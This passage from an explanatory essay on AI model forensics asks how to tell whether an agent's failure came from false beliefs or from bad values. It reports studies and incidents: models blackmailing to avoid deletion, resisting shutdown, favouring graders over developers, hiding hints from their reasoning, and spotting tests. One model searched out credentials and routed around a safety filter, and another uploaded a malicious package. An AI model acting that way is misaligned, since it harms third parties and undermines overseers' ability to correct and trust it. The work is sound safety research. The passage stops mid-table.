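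They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised the choice of review as a test, failed to understand which option would expose it, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover up. In the last case, its honesty about the review would not be evidence of what it knew when it took the shortcut.

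The number of shortcuts matters too. If the model takes a shortcut in 13% of runs, 100 runs produce about 13 shortcuts. If it covered up one shortcut in ten, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no cover-ups among those 13.

The verdict also depends on the definition of misalignment. This team calls a model misaligned only if it knew it was violating the user's intent. Under the three-way division, a model that gives too much weight to effort has faulty values whether or not it knew. Kimi K2 Thinking would then resemble the reckless agent, except that it gives too much weight to effort rather than to delay.

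### Interacting factors, incomplete changes and side effects

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues call environment changes "simple to implement, hard to implement well". One difficulty is that causes can mask one another. The database agent that is badly wrong on both counts would behave the same if an overseer corrected one fault at a time, so the overseer would conclude that neither fault mattered.

Singh and Kroiz, in *Why did my model do that?*, found a real example with a later model, Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review revealing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. When Singh and Kroiz replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never did so.

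They then removed possible motives one by one. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate once several other motives were gone.

Changing the email's recipient changed how often the model disclosed its concerns, from 88% of runs for the company's board to 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the model had cared only about the people under surveillance, the regulator and the reporter should have ranked higher. Singh and Kroiz infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered. The model's own explanations would not have been enough to identify its motives, since it cited many at once and the one it cited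 most did not have the largest effect.

A change may also be incomplete. Suppose an overseer suspects that the words "finish this tonight" made the database agent hurry, and deletes them from its instructions. If the same deadline appears in a project file that the agent reads, its behaviour will stay the same, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that the deadline wasn't the cause.

A change can also have side effects. For example, a warning about risk may also hint that the agent should wait. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them. When they removed one sentence from the prompt, an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The sentence may have suggested that the scenario called for drastic action, or it may have led the model to notice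 a threat to goals it already had. Deleting it removes both effects, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

Because these experiments can go wrong in so many ways, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues advise investigators to update very little when a prediction fails, unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have detected a real effect. This is sensible for a single experiment, but applying it throughout an investigation would make the favoured explanation almost impossible to refute. Testing a positive control, a model known to have the motive in question, helps to avoid this. If the experiment detects the motive in that model, then not finding it in another is stronger evidence that the motive is absent.

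They tried one such control, in which two models make the same bad payment. The user wants to repay a friend whose address contains the name "thompson", but the money goes to an address with "thompsom" instead. The first model had instructions to divert the money. The second did the job honestly, and the investigators then changed the spelling throughout its record, as if it had been given the wrong address. A good method should incriminate only the first model. Overseers could build a similar test for databases, with one agent trained to undervalue the data and another given a false report of the risk.

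### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Researchers can change an agent's beliefs through further training as well as by telling it something in a message. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used further training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers, and they call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers gave models beliefs under which the two kinds would behave differently.

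The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The documents described what parties such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers kept the claims out of the prompt because many were implausible, such as that the leadership insisted on a certain style of loop, and a model that read them there would probably not believe them. Models also recognised such prompts as tests. One called the grader's stated preference a trap and sided with the leadership instead.

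Early experiments, which changed a belief about only one party, failed for an instructive reason. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users could likewise learn that the grader likes something and conclude that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader wants a certain feature and the other party wants its opposite, while in the other the preferences are swapped. The measure is

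gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For coding styles they took the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, the method's one clear failure was towards the grader, which was the result they were looking for.

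They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, copies of later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, how strongly they favored one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

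In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the preferences were swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

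In the database decision, an agent that behaves better after learning something was misinformed. The late checkpoint also behaved much better after learning something, but it had learned whose approval it would win. An agent with good values that learns the grader's preference has no reason to break a promise that its developers want it to keep. So an overseer needs to know whether the new belief was about the harm or about the reward before treating a change in behaviour as proof of an earlier false belief.

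The method can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid retraining would both show a large gap. The method also measures retrained copies rather than the original model. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies cancels a side effect they share, but each copy's percentage is a poor estimate of how often the original model would lie.

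Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained and that cheated by editing the tests meant to check their code. For one coding style on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In the Kimi K2.5 pair, it rose only from 2 points to 15. This agrees with Redwood's separate judgement that Kimi had taken to reward-seeking less strongly. However, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed.

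### The shutdown dispute

The most public argument over an intervention is about models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the research group Palisade, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some interfered with the mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

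In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind traced this behaviour to confusion over two conflicting instructions. They examined an early version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stopped interfering with the shutdown when they stated that allowing it took priority.

In Palisade's trials, some models went on interfering after the instruction became clearer, so ambiguity can't be the whole cause of their behavior. They may have given too much weight to finishing the task or continuing to run, or they may just have been bad at following instructions.

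A different objection applies even to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because obeying a clearer order does not prove that the model was confused before. Two agents could both interfere with a shutdown at first, and both stop when the users say that the shutdown takes priority, for different reasons. The first wants to do whatever its users put first, but thinks there is a 60% chance that this means finishing the problems. The new wording corrects that belief. The second already knows that the users would rather it allowed the shutdown. It counts unfinished work as a loss of 15, disobeying an ordinary instruction as a loss of 10, and disobeying one that overrides everything else as a loss of 30, so the new wording makes disobeying worse for it than leaving the work unfinished.

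An investigator could separate them by varying the clarity and force of the instructions independently. A neutral note in the project files that ranks the two instructions would be enough to change the first agent's behavior. A stern order to respect the shutdown, with no mention of unfinished work, should have more effect on the second. The investigator could also ask the agent beforehand which instruction takes priority, although the case of the secret number is a reason to treat the answer with caution.

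In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list the shutdown results among findings that lack controls for simpler explanations. They describe the subject of Palisade's study as self-preservation, but the study's title refers to incomplete tasks, which fits a drive to finish just as well. Moving the shutdown to after the last problem could also help distinguish the two. An agent that cared only about finishing would then have no reason to interfere, while one that wanted to keep running would have as much reason as before.

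The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was confused, developers should write clearer instructions. If it understood an instruction but gave it too little weight, clearer wording will work only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, and the same underweighting may cause trouble in other situations.

### Test awareness

All of these experiments place the agent in a staged situation, and many models now notice. This is a serious problem for research on motives. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that capability tests measure what models can do, while alignment tests have to determine whether they will misbehave. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave differently in it than elsewhere.

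Singh and Kroiz distinguish evaluation awareness, where a model infers what a test measures and adjusts its behaviour, from simulation awareness, where it only notices that the setting is artificial. In the funding email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it had mentioned a test, so they judged that it had only simulation awareness.

Other models do seem to change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment by Neo Research, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and changed its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, so it isn't evidence that the model is more trustworthy.

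Even an agent's suspicion that it is being tested can spoil the database test. Suppose both agents believe that the risk is 10%, but each is 90% sure that it is in a test with no real data. The misinformed agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the data is real, so its expected loss falls from 100 to 10. The reckless agent wants to pass the test and counts a bad mark as a loss of 30.

| Agent, when told that the risk is 10% | Expected loss if sure that the data is real | Expected loss if 90% sure of a test |
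|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 100: waits | 10: runs the change |
| Reckless | 10: runs the change | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28: waits |

The diagnosis has reversed. An overseer who knew nothing of the agents' suspicions would call the misinformed agent reckless and the reckless one misinformed.

Both kinds of distortion occur in real models. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle that called for unconventional solutions, or as a simulation without consequences. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and prompts did little to prevent this, but it almost entirely stopped when it played against a human. Having an opponent may have made the harm seem real to the model, or the model may have thought that a person would catch it cheating.

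Singh and Kroiz handled this problem by excluding runs that mentioned a test, which was practical because fewer than 10% did. If 95 out of 100 runs mentioned a test, only five would remain, and those might be unusual in other ways. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues avoided the most obvious cue by training the new belief into the model instead of putting it in the prompt, but they expect that more capable models may come to recognise that it was planted. An overseer investigating a real failure has an advantage, because a faithful copy of the original situation should contain fewer signs of an experiment than an invented scenario.

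### How much evidence a claim of misalignment needs

An overseer can show that an agent did something without showing why. Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which kind of claim their evidence supports. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes some harm, whatever the behaviour's own cause. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. The cause may be something inside the model, a training signal, or a feature of the prompt.

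Under this scheme, the rate at which models disable a shutdown mechanism is behavioural evidence. The experiment with clearer priorities adds causal evidence about the wording of the prompt, but not about a motive. Gupta and colleagues recommend calling any conclusion about intent unsupported until someone has tested the alternative explanations.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the scoring can matter as much as the model being tested. Many studies use a language model to judge whether each answer is misaligned. The misalignment rate for one set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% across different judges and slightly different cut-offs. An overseer who changed the judge between the original runs and the informed ones could see the rate triple or fall by two thirds even if the agent had not changed.

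Demanding strong evidence also has drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objections that catastrophic risks may justify acting on preliminary findings, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reports and further investigation. They criticize describing uncertain findings as settled, because it wastes effort on the wrong problems and makes later warnings less credible.

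Confusion is an easy explanation to offer, which biases people toward it. In a comment on *Why did my model do that?*, a researcher who had studied o3's deliberate underperformance on tests wrote that people very often object that "the model is confused". The researcher's team ran many variations to answer this objection and found that neither instruction-following nor a wish to satisfy a grader fully explained the behaviour. The model seemed to be at least partly trying to avoid consequences for its deployment or capabilities. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because a capable model with bad aims would choose to act where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake.

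The claim that an agent was confused therefore needs the same testing as any other explanation. Whoever proposes it should name the false belief, predict that correcting it will stop the behaviour, and then correct it without adding pressure or hints. If the agent reports the corrected belief and carries on, that explanation has failed, and anyone who still blames confusion should have to name a different false belief. Overseers can respond before the question is settled. In the database example, an overseer who considers wrong values four times as probable as a false belief has good reason to require human approval for every change, while still recording a one-in-five chance that the agent didn't believe the message.

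## Evidence from inside the agent

If engineers can inspect the network that runs the database agent, they can check more directly than any rerun could whether the 10% figure was represented anywhere in it when the agent ran the change. Inspecting the network could also help identify execution errors, which can look like a false belief or wrong values from the outside.

### What a probe can find

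Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token (a short piece of text). A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these activations, such as whether a door is open. To build one, researchers record activations in many situations where they know the fact, train the classifier on most of these recordings and test it on the rest. If it predicts the fact well in the test, the activations contain information about that fact.

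A probe may recover information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the agent has read a log listing eight failures on older servers. Its activations will carry traces of the log, and a probe may recover the failure rate from them even if the rate played no part in the agent's choice. If the probe is a powerful classifier, it may even compute the rate from traces of the raw entries.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes this problem in a network of about 600,000 parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the digits of the answer perfectly. The experimenter then used activation patching to find out which activations the network relied on. This involves running the network on two sums, copying an activation from one calculation into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Some candidate mechanisms passed this test on fresh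 sums, but others failed even though they had looked just as convincing on the sums where the experimenter found them.

### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) uses probes to study whether an agent's bad moves come from its beliefs, its values, or how it turns these into actions. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons, and chooses left, right, up or down. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The researchers know the best move from every square, so they can tell when the agent errs.

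The researchers trained one probe for the agent's location, one for whether it held the key and one for whether the door was open. Together, the probes assign a probability to each of the 142 possible states of the game. The researchers applied them to activations just before the agent began to reason and again just before it moved. For the first reading, they made the agent choose a move without reasoning.

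A simple form of inverse reinforcement learning estimated the agent's values from its choices. It gave each state a value and adjusted the values until the moves the agent tended to make were the ones that led to higher-valued states.

Let g(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and let E mean the average over states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. If the agent took action *a*, and *a*′ stands for any of the four moves, then

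expected regret = E[max over *a*′ of g(*s*, *a*′)] − E[g(*s*, *a*)]

This is the value lost compared with knowing the true state and choosing the best move in it. It splits exactly into two parts:

belief-action gap = max over *a*′ of E[g(*s*, *a*′)] − E[g(*s*, *a*)]

value of perfect information = E[max over *a*′ of g(*s*, *a*′)] − max over *a*′ of E[g(*s*, *a*′)]

The gap is how much worse the agent's action was than the action that was best according to its own beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much the agent could have gained by learning the true state before choosing.

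The same calculation applies to the database decision, with losses in place of values. The agent that makes the execution error has a believed risk of 10% and a weight of 1,000. By its own figures, running the change has an expected loss of 100 and waiting has a loss of 20, a gap of 80. If it knew in advance whether this database would fail, it would wait in 10% of cases and run the change in the rest, for an expected loss of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 2 = 18, and the expected regret from running the change is 100 − 2 = 98.

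| Agent that runs the change | Believed risk | Weight on the data | Expected loss by its own figures | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Reckless | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Execution error | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 18 |

The 9.8 and the 8 are the most the first two agents would pay for a perfect test, as calculated earlier. Neither agent has a gap, because each did what its own beliefs and values favoured. A large gap is therefore evidence of an execution error, provided the estimates of belief and value are sound.

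Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43%, while the decoded beliefs became more spread out. By these measures, reasoning helped the agent act on the beliefs it had but did not make its beliefs about where it was more precise. On the 762 decisions in states left out of the probes' training data, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

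The inferred values are the weakest part of the calculation. On new states, the value model predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. Any error in the inferred values can appear as a gap, even if the agent followed its real values perfectly. Because the value model was more accurate after reasoning, some of the fall in the gap may be an improvement in the measurement.

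The probes were also less accurate after reasoning. On new states, the location probe's top prediction was within one step of the right square 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The agent's representation of its position may have become less certain, or the agent may have stopped representing its position at the tokens the researchers probed. The whole grid was in its prompt, so it could consult the grid again. Okcu and colleagues therefore say that their measures can't by themselves identify the cause of any particular failure.

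### Walls and keys

The study's most direct evidence of an execution error comes from three moves into walls. The researchers showed the model the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning, and asked which neighbouring squares were walls. In all three cases, the model correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

An agent that walks into a wall it can report seems to have failed between belief and action, although it may have briefly held a false belief that it lost when asked. Answering the question required a new computation, which may have recovered information the model didn't use when it moved. On 15 states where the researchers compared the two methods, the model's answers about walls were always right, while probes of the activations from its original decisions were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Three hand-picked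 cases also can't show how common such errors are.

A larger experiment tracked the agent's preferred move by stopping its reasoning at many points and making it choose. The agent's preference changed 682 times, but its answers about its surroundings switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the agent dropped a good move for a bad one, and in 66 of these all its answers stayed correct. This is better evidence that something other than a false belief can spoil a decision. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the questions covered only the neighbouring squares, the key and the door. An agent could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about where a corridor leads.

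Other bad moves look more like a misplaced goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model on similar grids. The model succeeded every time when a key opened a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Only 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. But in a grid with two equally short routes, the model also picked up a useless key 67% of the time.

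A model might make a detour for a key because it values keys or because it wrongly expects to need one. Probes for location can't distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could tell the model that the key does nothing and see whether it still makes the detour.

### The chain of thought as evidence

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to get about what happened before the model acted, and many of the hypotheses that investigators test in model forensics come from it. If the database agent wrote "this is only the staging copy", the overseer has a specific false belief to check.

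The agent's written reasoning also partly determines its choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the grid agent one problem together with the reasoning it had written for another, its choice mostly followed that reasoning. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the agent's second-choice move was correct. The agent switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

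By contrast, editing the activations had little effect. A readout from the last few tokens of reasoning predicted quite well how settled the agent's choice was, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Other edits might work better.

The agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning text. When the agent stated a decision in that text, its preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier. The later part of the text may therefore explain or check a choice the agent had already made.

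Researchers measure how often a model's reasoning leaves out a real cause by adding a misleading hint to a question, picking out the answers that the hint changed, and looking for any mention of the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports results for 10,506 such answers from open models.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
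| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An overseer who read only the final answers would miss the hint in two cases out of three, and one who read the reasoning would miss it in about one out of eight. The real rate of omission is probably higher, because the count relied on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without disclosing that it followed it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between model families, though all of them disclosed hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on quiz questions also applies when an agent has deleted a database.

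In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It said they apparently did so because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic retracted this diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

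In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were a simulation. Investigators later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of it.

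They then reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it uploaded about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live stopped it from uploading by that route. A model whose only fault was a false belief should have become more careful as the belief weakened. This one behaved as though possible harm to strangers mattered little until it was certain, which is much closer to how the reckless agent would behave.

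The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

### The labelling problem

Suppose engineers build a probe to detect whether the database agent registers a change as dangerous. The probe reads positive for 90% of reckless agents and for 30% of misinformed agents that had read a warning without taking it in. After one loss, a false belief was twice as probable as wrong values. A positive reading is three times as likely from a reckless agent, so it would make wrong values the more probable explanation, by 3 to 2.

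However, researchers can get the 90% and 30% figures only by testing the probe on agents already known to be reckless or misinformed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes this argument about detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest. To label them, researchers need to know what the model believed and wanted, which is what they hoped to learn from the detector.

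Smith and colleagues found throughout existing research that it is hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a deceitful character may be writing fiction. In one test, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model lied as the role required, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

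A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its answers were honest mistakes, and a researcher would be wrong to label them as lies.

The grid world avoids part of this problem because its researchers know the true location and can use it as the label. But the agent could see the whole grid, so its beliefs would usually be correct, and a probe trained on such cases may learn to track the true location regardless of what the agent believes. A probe for false beliefs needs training cases in which the agent is wrong, and someone has to establish what the agent believed in each.

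Researchers can use a model's chain of thought to label its statements as honest or deceptive. These labels are clear when the model writes out a plan to deceive, but any deception it doesn't write out is labelled honest, so a detector trained on them may learn only to recognise talk of deceiving. Researchers can also train a belief into the model with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, but then they have to use the same uncertain methods to check that the model really holds it.

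A third way is to design the agents' preferences and beliefs as well as the test. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians with fixed preferences and fixed beliefs about which of 24 places were open, then trained a network to infer both from the pedestrians' paths. They had labels only because they had chosen the preferences and beliefs themselves, and they point out that real behaviour doesn't come with such labels.

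Researchers can plant the cause of an error and then test whether a method finds it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and one of its tests is whether these descriptions can reveal that a misleading hint caused an error. Tests like this can give an error rate only for planted causes. Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple cases may well work on serious ones, but nobody can yet check whether it does.

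### What Claude Mythos Preview registered

In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used internal evidence to examine whether the model knew it was doing something it shouldn't. Investigators mainly used two tools. One picks out "features", patterns of activation that tend to appear with a particular concept. The other is a model that describes activations in words but can invent details.

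In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active at the first inspection and grew stronger during the memory search. Descriptions of its activations included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model registered the actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Anthropic suspected that the cause was the overzealous drive to finish, described earlier.

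In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy became active as it wrote the plan, but the descriptions of its activations presented the task as legitimate and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". The features alone would suggest that the model knew it was doing something wrong. Anthropic's interpretation is that it registered that it was getting around a check but did not regard this as wrong. If so, it had a false belief about what it was allowed to do.

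The investigators also tested whether such features influence behaviour. In the credentials session, they strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also made the model search for credentials less often, but in this case because the option no longer came up. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and a negative judgement of it. If so, engineers could detect the model's negative judgement of the search even though it was too weak to prevent the search. These results come from earlier versions of the model and would need to be repeated on many more sessions to support a general claim.

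The internal evidence about Claude Mythos 5 is weaker. Of 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated, 44 had activations whose description indicated that the surroundings were real. Activations resembling words such as "perhaps" were also slightly more common than in comparison text (11.6% against 8.2%). Anthropic calls these results inconclusive. As with any probe, they can't establish what the model concluded, because a model that has just loaded a genuine payment page will carry information that the page is genuine whether or not it has drawn that conclusion.

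Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Internal evidence can help investigators find a situation in which the model does something plainly bad, or moderately support one interpretation of the model's behavior. In both of Anthropic's investigations, the transcripts had already established what the model did, and the internal evidence only helped to interpret it.

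### Whether a model has one set of beliefs and motives

All these methods assume that the agent has beliefs or motives to find. Smith and colleagues defend a practical version of this assumption, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Programmers constantly treat models this way. When they decide that a model wrongly "thinks" a project uses a certain tool, and correct it, the model's work usually improves. There is also evidence that models are consistent. Graham and colleagues found that leading models rarely gave incompatible answers to clear questions, and Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices roughly followed their stated probabilities.

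The first argument against is that we know much less about a model than about an animal. We can usually assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and either can change with the wording of a prompt. It is also hard to catch a model acting against its words in conversation, because it produces only words. Smith and colleagues think agents may be easier to judge because they also take actions.

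But agents can be inconsistent. When Anthropic's investigators reminded Claude Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. The reminder was still in its context, and nobody had withdrawn it. If the agent's understanding of what the task allowed and the weight it gave to staying within the task were both fixed, it should have stopped about as often in both cases.

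An overseer can still describe such a model in terms of beliefs and values if the description includes the conditions under which it holds. "It gives too little weight to its limits" wrongly predicts how the model behaves just after a reminder. "It gives its limits less weight the longer it has been working towards something else" fits both results and suggests a different repair. If the database agent behaves this way, an instruction at the start of a long task to wait for the backup will do little good, and the overseer should have the system repeat it immediately before every command that can destroy data.

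## What an agent can find out about its own failure

Suppose the misinformed agent and the reckless agent each run 100 changes at a true risk of 10%, then review their own records.

| Agent | Losses of data expected | Losses of data seen | Total loss on the agent's own scale | Total loss if it had always waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Reckless | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

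The misinformed agent saw ten times as many losses as it predicted, so it can discover its false belief with a predictive check. The reckless agent predicted the losses correctly, and on its own scale it did better than if it had waited. When it reviews its decision, it finds no failure, although the owners count the same losses as 10,000.

An agent can check its beliefs against outcomes, because outcomes don't depend on what it believes. It has no similar check on its values if it judges outcomes by those same values.

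Both halves of this asymmetry have exceptions. An agent that shared the owners' weights but wrongly put the risk at 30% would always wait, so it would never see a result that contradicted that figure. An agent can discover that its weights are wrong if it treats them as an estimate of what somebody else wants.

### Treating the objective as an estimate

Suppose an agent aims to serve the owners' weights, whatever they are. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the owners count losing the data as 100 and a 10% chance that they count it as 1,000. The average is 190, so with a 10% risk of losing the data, the agent computes an expected loss of 19 and plans to run the change. The owners then order it to wait. If owners with a weight of 1,000 would give that order 95% of the time, and owners with a weight of 100 would give it 5% of the time, the probability of the higher weight rises from 10% to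 68%. The expected loss rises to 71, so the agent waits.

The agent had given this order only a 14% chance, so it came as a surprise, much as the extra losses did to the misinformed agent. The agent's world model now includes what the owners want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses the same idea to give an agent a reason to let people switch it off, because the agent can learn from their decision if it knows its estimate of utility may be wrong.

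As before, learning what the owners want won't change a reckless agent that counts the loss as 100 for its own sake.

### Inverse reward design

A written reward can be evidence in the same way as an order. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward with only grass and dirt in mind. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

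Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what they really want:

P(written reward given true reward) is proportional to exp(β × average true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

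To apply this to the database decision, suppose again that half the training databases had a 1% risk and half had a 30% risk. The designers wrote a penalty of 100 for losing the data. The agent considers four possible true penalties, equally likely at first, and assumes the designers chose from the same four. The table gives the average true loss in training for each combination.

| True penalty | If they write 10 | If they write 100 or 1,000 | If they write 5,000 |
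|---|---|---|---|
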